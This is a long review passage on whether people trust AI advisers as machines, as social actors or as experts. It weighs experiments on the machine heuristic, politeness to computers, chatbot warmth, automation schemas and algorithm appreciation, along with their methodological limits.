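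Many of the studies were also too small to rule out a modest effect. Among those that reported a sample size, the median was about 336 participants. An experiment that split 336 people equally between two bylines would detect a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation slightly less than half the time. Only nine of the 47 studies reported preregistration (recording the planned analysis in advance), so researchers in the others had more freedom to look for conditions under which an effect appeared.

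In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, in the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the tweet's accuracy and bias, and the source's credibility and objectivity. The type of profile had no significant effect in the whole sample. Participants who endorsed an AI version of the machine heuristic gave more favourable ratings on all four measures.

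Jung and colleagues conclude that the heuristic now seems to affect judgements largely regardless of whether the source is human or AI, so the link with belief supports the theory less than it first appears to. In the earlier equation, $b_2$ was not close to zero. It is not obvious why a belief about machines would make a journalist's tweet more credible. One explanation is that people who agree with favourable statements about AI also rate other things favourably. In the flight-booking experiment, by contrast, the belief made no difference to how people treated the human agent.

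Jung and colleagues did find a difference between the two profiles, but only among people with a strong belief in the heuristic. This is closer to what the theory predicts, but they ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. They suggest that people still recognise whether a source is human or AI, but that this has stopped affecting their evaluations as AI has become normal.

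### A belief measured too late

Ballot and colleagues' experiment shows why a correlation between belief and persuasion can mislead. They recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Two groups then debated their theories for three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.0, an Anthropic language model. The researchers told one of these groups that they were talking to an AI, and the other that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group talked to the model about their experiences with the fire department. The final sample was 554 people.

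The researchers expected the AI label to work better, partly because people might think a machine was neutral. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.06 points out of 100 in the group with the AI label and rose by 0.82 in the control group. But it fell by 5.88 points more in the group with the human label than in the group with the AI label, and participants thought the supposed human was more neutral than the AI. The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so those who remained may have been easier to persuade. The removed participants had similar initial beliefs, ages and education, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

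In the group with the AI label, stronger belief in the machine heuristic correlated with higher ratings of the AI's neutrality (r = .51) and with a larger change of mind (r = .33). If the researchers had tested only this group, they might have concluded that this belief made the AI persuasive.

But Ballot and colleagues measured the belief after the debate, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which way the effect ran. Participants may have agreed that "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", one of the seven statements, because the AI had just persuaded them, or disagreed because the debate had irritated them. Something else could also explain the correlation, such as a general willingness to agree with whatever one has just read.

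Mediation analysis, a common method for testing explanations, has the same problem. Researchers use it to estimate how much of a label's effect passes through a belief or perception. If $X$ is the label, $M$ the belief and $Y$ the outcome, they fit two equations:

$$M = i_1 + aX + e_1, \qquad Y = i_2 + c'X + bM + e_2$$

The product $ab$ is the indirect effect, the part of the label's effect that supposedly passes through the belief. When researchers assign the label at random, $a$ measures the label's effect on the belief. But they haven't assigned the belief at random, so $b$ is still a correlation between the belief and the outcome. It will differ from zero if the outcome changes the belief, or if something else affects both.

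Ballot and colleagues ran such an analysis with perceived neutrality as $M$. The human label raised perceived neutrality by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 5.65 points less confidence in the conspiracy theory. The indirect effect was a reduction of 3.86 points (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 5.91). The interval reflects sampling uncertainty and is not evidence that neutrality caused the reduction. The analysis could give the same numbers if the human label persuaded people for some other reason and those who changed their minds then described their partner as neutral.

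In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) treated the machine heuristic as an outcome. In an experiment with 480 people, they tested whether it depended on who had checked a claim, the topic and the method of correction. This is a reasonable way to study what people think of a particular fact-checker. But if the label can change the score, a score collected after people see the label can't also measure what they believed beforehand.

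Researchers could avoid much of this problem by measuring the belief a week or two earlier, in an apparently unrelated survey. The outcome could not then have affected the answers, although people with strong beliefs might still differ in other ways. A better test would try to change the belief in a randomly chosen half of the participants, for example by having them read evidence that hiring software had favoured some applicants unfairly. All participants could then rate a news article with either a human or an AI byline. If the evidence lowered ratings only for the AI byline, the result would be much harder to explain without a belief about machines.

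### How it differs from the perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is a belief about how often a machine is right, whereas the original machine heuristic is a belief about whether it is biased. A machine can be unbiased and still choose badly. For example, Sundar lists randomness along with objectivity among the qualities that people attribute to machines, and a random selection of news would have no political bias but might leave out every important story. Newer definitions of the heuristic include better performance in general, so the two beliefs now overlap more than they did in 2008.

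The theories also explain different behaviour. The schema applies to an aid that people can watch succeed and fail over many trials. The machine heuristic explains how a cue triggers a judgement of credibility, often about a single article or message. It doesn't include all-or-none thinking and makes no specific prediction about errors. After an error, a person might give up the rule, apply it less often or decide that the machine was objective but had bad data, and all three would be compatible with the theory.

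A researcher could add the assumption that people react badly when a machine violates their expectations. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* cites a study by Tandoc, Yao and Wu in which an AI author lost credibility when readers thought it had not written objectively. But in another study it cites, opinionated writing made a message less credible whether the author was human or AI, so readers may simply dislike opinion in the news.

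The machine heuristic, unlike the perfect automation schema, includes a prediction about appearance. Sundar expected people to think of a machine as less objective if it had a human-like design. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same advice, with the same accuracy, one through a plain display and the other through a talking face, and telling both that the adviser is automated. If the machine heuristic is at work, people who believe in it should find the plain display more objective before either version has made a mistake.

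## Whether people treat conversational AI as a machine or as a person

A talking face could also make advice harder to reject, if people respond to it as they would to a person. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, developed the main theory of such responses, called computers as social actors. According to the theory, people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. For example, they might be polite to a computer, or judge it by gender stereotypes, even though they know it is a machine.

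Reeves and Nass (1996) made a strong version of this claim in *The Media Equation*, based on 35 studies. They argued that everyone responds this way, including technology experts, and that plain text on a screen is enough to produce the response. In their account, people never evolved a way to tell real social partners from imitations, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can reason their way out of the response, as when they remind themselves that a frightening film is only a film, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up.

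### Politeness to a computer

People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass tested whether people extend this courtesy to computers. In their experiment, 22 people, one at a time, learned 20 facts about American life from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. After each fact, participants said how much they already knew about the subject. They believed the computer used their answers to choose what to show next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, marked it and displayed a message praising its own performance.

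Half the participants evaluated the computer by answering questions on it, and the other half answered on a different computer across the room. They rated how well each of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly", described the session. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less. Reeves and Nass had predicted both results, because polite answers tend to resemble each other more than honest ones do.

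The position of the second computer might have affected the ratings, so Reeves and Nass repeated the experiment with a paper questionnaire in its place. Ratings on paper were also lower and more varied. In another version, the computer spoke aloud. People were polite to it again, but they responded no more socially to the voice than to text.

These experiments compared two ways of asking about a computer and included no human tutor, so they can't show that people treat computers and people alike. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), however, participants made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz also reported, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, that people behave differently with computers than with other people. The politeness result is therefore stronger evidence that people respond socially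 to computers than that they respond to them just as they do to people.

### What "mindless" means

When Reeves and Nass explained their prediction afterwards, every participant denied that they would change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was unconscious and wrote that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". But participants would also have denied being polite if something else had caused the difference in evaluations, so their denials support this conclusion only to the extent that other causes can be ruled out.

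Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, call people's social responses to computers mindless, a term they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. They mean that people apply a script for dealing with other people and ignore the signs that a computer is not a social being. A script is a stored sequence of behaviour for a familiar situation, such as ordering a drink at a bar. A person can follow a script while paying close attention to the task.

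One experiment that Nass and Moon review is close to the problem of automated advice. People thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. A television doesn't make the programmes it shows, but people seem to have credited the "specialist" set as they would a human specialist.

Nass and Moon deny that people sincerely believe computers are human. Reeves and Nass had chosen participants who used computers daily, many of whom also wrote programs, because they were least likely to think a computer had feelings. Participants who seemed polite to a computer might instead have been polite to its programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that nobody reported thinking of the programmer, but this is a weak argument, since on their own theory people cannot report why they respond socially. Their better reply is that participants who used two computers assumed the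 same person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer would have raised the ratings on both machines.

Researchers can now measure the belief that machines are social entities, which Nass and Moon think is unnecessary for a social response. The HRI Scale Database's page *Machines As Social Entities (MASE)* lists 14 statements from a scale published in 2024, including "Machines can have social skills" and "Machines can feel joy". If only people who agree with such statements respond socially to a chatbot, sincere belief is a better explanation than mindlessness. Earlier attempts to decide between the two explanations had mixed results, according to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.

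### Rival predictions for a chatbot

The machine heuristic should make people trust a chatbot less when it seems more human, while Reeves and Nass's theory suggests the reverse. The table shows what follows from each theory if the answers are equally accurate and users know they are talking to an AI.

| Change to the chatbot | Computers as social actors | Machine heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| It has a human name or uses "I" | People trust it more and accept more of its wrong answers | People think it less objective and accept fewer of its wrong answers |
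| It is warm | People trust it more and accept more of its wrong answers, partly because disagreeing feels rude | People trust it less on factual questions and accept fewer of its wrong answers |
| It hedges ("I'm not sure") | People accept fewer answers, as they would from an unsure person | People accept fewer answers, because they expect a machine to be certain |
| It apologises for an error | People forgive it more readily | No clear prediction |

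Both theories predict that people will accept fewer answers when an AI hedges, so an ordinary experiment on hedging would not separate them. Comparing "I'm not sure" with a display reading "confidence: 60%" might help, after checking that people take the two to express equal doubt. If the machine heuristic is at work, people who believe in it should be more willing to follow the numerical version. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designers, recommends uncertainty statements and simple admissions of error for work tasks because they can temper excessive expectations and keep trust stable, which would be useful under either theory.

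The predictions in the middle column depend on the extra assumption that more human-like cues produce a stronger social response. The computer in the politeness experiment had almost none of these cues, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". If text alone is enough to produce a social response, people already treat a plain chatbot as a social actor, and a name or a friendly manner might add nothing. Reeves and Nass's result with voices fits this possibility. However, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, cite a 2008 study by Gong in which people rated digital characters as more competent and trustworthy the more human they looked.

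The theory also doesn't specify how many cues are enough to make a machine a social partner, and Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that no universal threshold exists. Without one, a researcher who finds that giving a chatbot a human name has no effect can conclude either that the chatbot was already social enough or that it was still not social enough. If the name made people follow the chatbot less, that result would be much harder to reconcile with the theory.

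### Liking a chatbot and following it

People may like a chatbot more without following its advice more. Eun-Ju Lee, a former student of Nass, titled a 2009 paper on computers that flatter their users "I like you, but I won't listen to you". If the politeness effect is real, people may also report more trust in a chatbot when the chatbot itself asks them than when a separate questionnaire does, even if they don't rely on it any more.

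Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied what makes people trust a chatbot and think of it as human. Their 115 participants had more than 2,000 interactions with language-model chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what another person is thinking or feeling, predicted every outcome the researchers measured, including trust, usefulness, closeness and how human the chatbot seemed. Competence predicted all of them except how human the chatbot seemed.

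Trust in chatbots appears to have at least two sources. People trusted warmer chatbots more and also found them more human, which fits the theory that people treat computers as social actors. Competence also increased trust, but it did not make the chatbots seem more human. This second result could reflect a belief about machines, but it doesn't have to, because people have good reason to trust any adviser more if it is more competent. The effects were stronger for subjective topics, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones. The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show whether people followed more of the advice.

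In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured reliance more directly. They randomly assigned 199 people to a warm or a neutral chatbot and asked them six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Its answer appeared automatically, and participants could not move on for ten seconds. They could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded which web pages they visited.

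Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more than with the neutral chatbot's, as the theory of computers as social actors predicts. This is evidence against the machine heuristic's prediction that a machine-like manner should be an advantage on factual questions like these. But the experiment had only about 300 wrong answers for each chatbot, three shown to each of about 100 people, and they all concerned a handful of questions. Firm conclusions about the size of the effect would require repeating the experiment with more questions.

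The chatbot's warmth seems to have affected whether people agreed with its answers more than whether they checked them. Checking depended mainly on people's existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them. Some checked every answer, and others never did. The warm chatbot therefore increased over-reliance, but there is less reason to think it increased automation bias in the strict sense, where an automated answer replaces a person's own search.

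It is also unclear whether politeness caused the effect. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the warm chatbot made people less certain, which could make them more likely to accept its answer even if they had no wish to please it. To test this, researchers could adapt the classic experiment by having half the participants type their final answer to the chatbot and the other half enter it on a separate page that the chatbot supposedly cannot see. If people accept more wrong answers when they reply to the chatbot, politeness is probably part of the cause. The machine heuristic alone should not produce this difference, because a belief that the chatbot is accurate should apply wherever people enter their answer.

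The earlier research that Yazan and colleagues review is mixed. In a 2024 study by Xiao and others, people saw less risk in warmer chatbots but were no more willing to accept them. In a 2025 study by Takayanagi and others, people put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser even though its guidance was worse.

There is less evidence about forgiveness. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cao and others in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily if it seemed more human. That supports the social prediction, but forgiveness could mean that people felt less annoyed or that they kept taking the chatbot's advice, and only the second would affect reliance. An experiment on apologies would need to record whether people follow the next answer and whether that answer is right, since an apology that keeps people using a chatbot is helpful only if the chatbot is accurate.

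### Replications of the politeness effect

Nobody closely repeated the original politeness experiment for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), repeated it with 132 people, using the original script and procedure. In the version she copied, about ten people had answered on each computer. The average rating was 5.6 when people answered on the computer they were rating and 4.5 when they answered on a different one, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations. Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 on both. Given her sample size, a true gap of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely.

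Heyselaar mentions that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case her participants might have been polite on both machines. The average ratings are compatible with this, since those on the same computer hardly changed between the two studies, while those on the different computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. But Dutch participants in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Stanford students did in the 1990s. A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle this, because people don't expect paper to share data with a computer. The original experiment included one, but Heyselaar left it out because a change of medium could itself affect the ratings.

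Other attempts with different devices have also failed. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002) reported that people were not polite to small computers. A replication atlas lists one replication of *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). Leichtmann and Nitsch ran that experiment with robots in 2020, and the results did not support the prediction. But Gambino and colleagues count a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones as a success.

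Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had seen a computer behave socially. In a study she cites, people talked to a chatbot over three weeks, and their ratings of its likability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation.

The novelty explanation would be more convincing with an independent measure of what counts as new. Heyselaar classes a text chatbot from 2003 as old technology and a voice-operated navigation system from 2005 as new. She also counts robots as new in a 2016 study and as old in a 2021 study. These classifications fit the results, but someone who did not know the results might have classified the devices differently. Smartphones were hardly new in 2018, so the success with them is also hard to explain by novelty.

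*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond socially to computers but that older adults do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This contradicts Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone does. It also suggests that familiarity alone does not remove the response, because many people in their late forties have used computers for decades. What people learned about computers when young may matter more.

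None of this shows that people have stopped responding socially to conversational AI. The tutor in the politeness experiment followed a fixed script, whereas a modern chatbot can answer whatever the user writes, often in the first person. But there are signs of a weaker response to chatbots too. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a conversational human style still increased social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. These effects were on how people felt about the chatbot and the brand it represented, so they don't show whether people have become less likely to follow a friendly chatbot's advice.

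### Learned scripts and mixed responses

Gambino and colleagues propose that people now have scripts for dealing with machines, learned from using machines. A person who has found that a voice assistant works best with short commands might speak to it curtly without thinking, though they would not speak to a waiter that way. This behaviour is mindless in Nass and Moon's sense of being automatic, but the person did not learn the script from dealing with people.

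This revision could explain why people respond socially in some experiments and not in others. It also fits the finding that children's social responses to robots declined over time. In another study that Gambino and colleagues cite, people did not trust a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months. But a theory that allows both human and machine scripts can explain either change, and Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out what the machine scripts are.

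Another explanation they offer for the failed experiments is that participants noticed they were dealing with a machine and deliberately treated it as one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by distracting people. If people are suppressing a social response, they should become polite again when distracted. If they have learned an automatic script for machines, distraction should make no difference.

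Distracting people would also help test the machine heuristic. In the interview *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), Eun-Ju Lee points out that both theories concern people who are not thinking hard but lead to opposite conclusions. If people mindlessly treat computers as people, they should distinguish least between human and machine advisers when they are thinking least. But people also rely most on mental shortcuts when they are thinking least, so if they use the machine heuristic, they should distinguish most then. An experiment could give everyone identical advice, attribute it to a person or an AI, and ask half the participants to remember a long number at the same time. The results would support Reeves and Nass if the memory task narrowed the gap between the two advisers, and the machine heuristic if it widened the gap in the AI's favour.

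Existing experiments with labels do not show conclusively whether people treat conversational AI as a machine or as a person. Jung and colleagues found no overall difference between a journalist's profile and a news bot's, which they call the evanishing effect. Reeves and Nass would predict equal treatment, but the same result could occur if readers paid little attention to the profile. In Ballot and colleagues' debates about conspiracy theories, the same language model was more persuasive when people thought it was human. This is evidence against both equal treatment and an advantage for machines. A defender of Reeves and Nass could reply that telling people they are talking to an AI makes them think about the source, and that the theory allows an exception in that case.

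Lee's model combines the two theories. It proposes that people usually pay little attention to the kind of source they are dealing with, and apply the machine heuristic only when something contradicts their expectations and makes them notice the source. Someone might chat with a travel assistant much as they would with a clerk, and think of it as a machine only after it books a hotel in the wrong city. Lee said in 2024 that the model still needed empirical testing. The model would have to explain cases like the hotel booking, in which the belief that machines are accurate would come to mind just after the machine had made an obvious mistake.

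## The case that people trust expertise rather than machines

Much of the evidence that people believe machines are superior comes from comparing a machine with an ordinary person. Students, for example, expected far fewer errors from the contrast detector than from a previous participant. A sceptic can reply that these students expected a machine to beat a novice, which is a sensible guess for many tasks. On this view, people follow whichever adviser they think is more expert, without any general belief that machines are superior, and would often prefer a skilled person to a machine.

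Lerch, Prietula and Kulik provided early evidence for this view in a 1997 chapter, *The Turing Effect*. They studied trust in expert systems, programs that apply rules based on human specialists' knowledge. People trusted an expert system more than a human novice, but not more than a human expert.

This result is compatible with a modest version of the authority hypothesis, since a person can think that machines are more accurate than most people and still prefer a specialist. Someone filling in a tax return may have only their own judgement, a friend's opinion and a piece of software, and may defer to the software even though they would have ranked an accountant above it. The sceptical argument is therefore more about why people defer to machines than how often they do.

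If only expertise matters, people should trust experts more than novices, but trust a machine and a human of equal expertise equally. Testing this requires comparing expert and novice machines with expert and novice humans. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested only machines. Their 41 participants looked for targets with an imperfect aid, and were more willing to follow a highly confident aid if the researchers had described it as an expert rather than a novice. In Merino's exploratory study of business decisions, people trusted a partner more when they thought it was human, but the expert knowledge they attributed to it also mattered, so expertise and humanness may both affect trust.

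### The imperfect automation schema

In an online experiment published in 2024, Rieger and colleagues asked participants to assess simulated medical X-rays with help from an adviser presented as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Each participant kept the same adviser through three phases, in which its support was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. The researchers measured how much participants said they trusted the adviser, how reliable they thought it was, and their trust behaviour, meaning what they did with its advice.

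Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI second and the novice least, and they ranked the advisers' reliability in the same order. Trust and trust behaviour fell after the advisers made errors and recovered when their support became perfect again. The researchers found no difference in how much participants forgave the three advisers.

The perfect automation schema predicts that people will trust a machine more than a person at first and lose more trust in it after an error. The AI started with more trust than the novice, so it should have lost more, but people forgave the two equally, although a finding of no difference can't rule out a small one. The equal forgiveness is stronger evidence against the schema than the expert's lead over the AI, because a defender could say that the theory only compares machines with ordinary people.

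Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan reported a similar result in 2000. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The same program controlled the pump in both cases. Trust dropped quickly in both cases when performance declined.

In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define the new pattern as lower trust in AI-based support than in human support, with the same loss and slow recovery of trust after a failure. The first part of this definition holds for human experts but not for all human advisers, because participants trusted the novice less than the AI.

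### An experienced colleague against two kinds of machine

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin had suggested the name after running three online experiments between November 2020 and April 2021. In one, participants decided whether to grant loans to fictional applicants. In another, participants estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was brighter than a cutoff and so had to be treated as possibly malignant tissue. The last used almost the same visual task, but with orange dots that stood for reactive particles at a chemical plant.

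Each participant made ten decisions with one adviser, which was either an AI based on neural networks, a conventional decision support system with a fixed algorithm, or a colleague with long experience of similar cases. The researchers told everyone that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, the adviser made one obvious mistake on the seventh decision, such as recommending a full loan for someone with no job and large debts. Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 and, on a seven-point scale, whether they would want this type of adviser alone to judge them.

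| Task | Measure | Experienced colleague | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Trust (0–100) | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | Trust (0–100) | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant | Trust (0–100) | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |
| Loans | Willing to be judged by it alone (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.68 | 3.93 |
| X-rays | Willing to be judged by it alone (1–7) | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.10 |
| Chemical plant | Willing to be judged by it alone (1–7) | 2.35 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

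In all three experiments, participants trusted the colleague significantly more than either machine. In the loan and X-ray tasks, the researchers also checked whether participants were more lenient towards the colleague after the mistake, and found that they were not.

Participants also did not seem to think that their advisers were nearly perfect. On average, they rated the reliability of their adviser, human or machine, at about 85% in the loan task, 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the chemical plant task. The true figure was 90% for those who saw the mistake and 100% for the rest. But participants received no feedback during the ten decisions, so someone who misjudged the brightness of an X-ray could have mistaken good advice for bad. The ratings are therefore not a pure measure of what people believed about the adviser beforehand.

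The researchers also removed 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the adviser too much or had not been paying attention. These were about 17% of the roughly 450 participants who saw the mistake. The rule is reasonable for a study of average trust, but it would have removed anyone who believed that the machine could not be wrong. The experiments are therefore good evidence about typical attitudes but weak evidence about whether a minority has extreme faith in machines.

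The loan task is also hard for the sceptic to explain. Participants trusted the colleague more, although the type of adviser made no significant difference to how reliable they thought the advice was or how far they departed from it. If trust depended only on expertise, and people judged expertise by accuracy, the type of adviser should not have affected trust either.

Responsibility may account for the remaining difference. Participants in the loan task agreed more strongly that the colleague took responsibility for its actions (5.08 on a seven-point scale) than that the AI (3.66) or the conventional system (3.40) did. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Because a colleague can answer for recommending a bad loan, a person might reasonably call the colleague more trustworthy without expecting fewer mistakes or following more of the colleague's advice.

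### A machine as judge

Participants' preferences changed when they imagined being the person assessed. In the loan task, they were more willing to be judged by either machine than by the human. In the X-ray task, only their preference for the conventional system over the human was significant, and in the chemical plant task, only their preference for the AI was. The chemical plant result is harder to interpret because that task involved assessing containers of chemicals, not people, so participants instead imagined living near a storage site.

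The Berlin researchers suggest that people who are being judged care most about fairness and see machines as objective and consistent. This is close to the machine heuristic, so the experiments that most challenged one belief about machines may contain evidence for another. An applicant might prefer a program because their accent will not count against them, but the same person might prefer an experienced colleague's advice when working as a loan officer.

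However, the researchers did not measure beliefs about objectivity, and their explanation doesn't fit every result. If people wanted an unbiased judge, the AI should have had an advantage in the X-ray task too, but its score was close to the human's. All nine averages were also below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so people were generally reluctant to be judged by any of these advisers alone, even when they preferred the machine.

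People also do not always prefer a machine for decisions about other people's prospects. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support*, studied personnel selection and bonus payments, and found that people trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones. They trusted a combination of human and machine about as much as a human alone. Some participants saw a preselection of mostly male candidates, a possible sign of unfair bias, and their reaction did not depend on whether a human or a machine had supported the decision. If people thought machines were especially impartial, they might have reacted more negatively when a machine was involved.

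### Algorithm appreciation

The main evidence against the sceptic comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*. They gave people identical numerical advice, varied only its supposed source and measured how far people moved their estimates towards it (the "weight of advice"). In each of the experiments below, people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm.

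| What people estimated | Supposed human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's position in the charts | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 48 other people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, repeated | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

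Other researchers did not expect this. Logg and colleagues showed the materials for the attraction experiment to 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, they predicted that the human advice would have an advantage of 0.14, but the algorithm had an advantage of about 0.11.

The sceptic would point out that none of the human sources in the table is an expert. Bogert's *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* likewise compared an algorithm with a human crowd. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people preferred to have their bonus depend on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's. But the researchers had described the algorithm as a sophisticated model by experienced transportation analysts, and had said nothing similar about the other participant.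 The sceptic would predict this result, because the algorithm was presented as the work of experts.

Logg and colleagues left experts out because a patient who follows a doctor more than a computer may or may not be making a mistake, depending on how good the doctor and the computer are. The researchers used the same number under both labels so that they could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the advice.

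The first experiment in the table is also harder for the sceptic to explain than the others. The researchers told one group that the advice was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and the other that an algorithm had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates. In both cases the information came from laypeople, and the algorithm added only a calculation that the researchers didn't describe. People gave the algorithm's version 50% more weight. They may have assumed that the calculation removed errors that a simple average would keep, which would be a belief about the method rather than about machines in general. But it would still be a belief that an algorithm improves on human judgement, and respect for a specialist can't explain it.

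Logg and colleagues came closest to testing advice from an expert in an experiment on predicting world events, such as whether Britain would trigger its departure from the European Union by a certain date. The human advice came from competitors in a forecasting tournament, and laypeople again gave more weight to the algorithm. However, the analysis combined these forecasts with guesses of a person's weight, for which the human adviser was just another person. The tournament was also open to thousands of people around the world, so the study's participants may not have thought of its competitors as experts.

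The same experiment included 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to any advice. They were less accurate than the laypeople when the advice came from an algorithm, because they ignored most of it. Their expertise therefore reduced their deference to machines, as one would expect if people compare an adviser with themselves.

### How much people underuse an algorithm they prefer

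Giving an algorithm more weight than a person is a long way from thinking it infallible. Suppose that a person's errors and an adviser's errors are independent and average out to zero. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the person's own errors and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the adviser's, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

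If the advice comes from one equally good person, the two variances are equal and $w$ is 0.5. Averaging the estimates of 314 such people divides the variance by 314, so the ideal weight is 314/315, or almost 1.

Logg and colleagues used these two benchmarks in a further experiment with 671 people. They described the human adviser as one participant chosen at random from a pool of 314, and the algorithm as based on the estimates of all 314. Participants gave the algorithm more weight (0.34) than the person (0.24), but they fell further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm (by 0.66) than for the person (by 0.26).

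Under the formula, a weight of 0.34 would be ideal if the variance of the algorithm's errors were about twice that of the person's own. Someone who thought the algorithm nearly perfect would give its answer much more weight, although the average may hide a minority who adopted that answer outright.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which human adviser the machine is compared with. Machines tend to do well against other participants and worse against specialists, but physicians are an exception. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, researchers gave physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Both radiologists and other physicians rated the advice more highly when it was labelled as the AI's, according to *AI advice on x-rays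 improves interpretation among nonexperts*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Physicians know more than most people about what radiologists get wrong, and perhaps about what AI can do with an X-ray, so the preference for experts may be strongest among people who have little basis for judging either.

The results also depend on what is measured. The Berlin researchers' main finding concerns what people said about their trust, whereas Logg and colleagues measured how far people changed their answers. In the loan task, people trusted an expert colleague more than the machines, but reliance did not differ significantly. The difference in measures doesn't fully explain the results, though, because people sometimes rely more on experts too. In one experiment, participants chose whether to act immediately or wait in a medical or financial case, and then received a recommendation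 from a human expert or an AI. They changed their decisions more in response to the expert, though how much more depended on the setting.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion* (2019) that people are more willing to trust an algorithm with a task that seems objective, requiring measurement and calculation, than with one that seems to require taste or intuition. This fits earlier findings, which Logg and colleagues review, that people rely more on friends than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes.

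The attraction experiment can be reconciled with this, although people gave an algorithm more weight even on a romantic question. The participants were predicting how somebody else would rate a stranger, and a prediction can be right or wrong. Choosing a film for oneself is different, because a friend who knows one's taste has information that an unfamiliar program lacks.

The Berlin experiments are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on objectivity. Estimating the share of bright or orange pixels suits a computer, so the colleague's lead over the AI should have been smallest in those tasks. But it was smallest in the loan task, at about 8 points, compared with 17 in the X-ray task and 12 in the chemical plant task. The researchers do not report a test of this difference, so it may be due to chance. Participants may also have responded more to the story about cancer or dangerous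 chemicals than to the pixels.

People might want an expert when a mistake would be serious, even if the task suits a machine. Pearson (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human gave conflicting advice. Trust in the human rose as people perceived more risk. Perceived risk could therefore explain why people trusted machines less in the medical tasks, even if those tasks seemed no less objective than the others.

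People can also disagree with researchers about who is an expert. *Out with the humans, in with the machines*, a forecasting study by Prahl and Van Swol, found that participants rated human advisers as more expert and more useful than machine advisers. People who count experience or judgement as part of expertise may consider a machine less expert even when it is equally accurate. The claim that people trust expertise would then be hard to test, because researchers could explain any preference for a human by saying that the human seemed more expert. Researchers need to measure perceived expertise separately, and before people say whom they trust.

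### Language models and human experts

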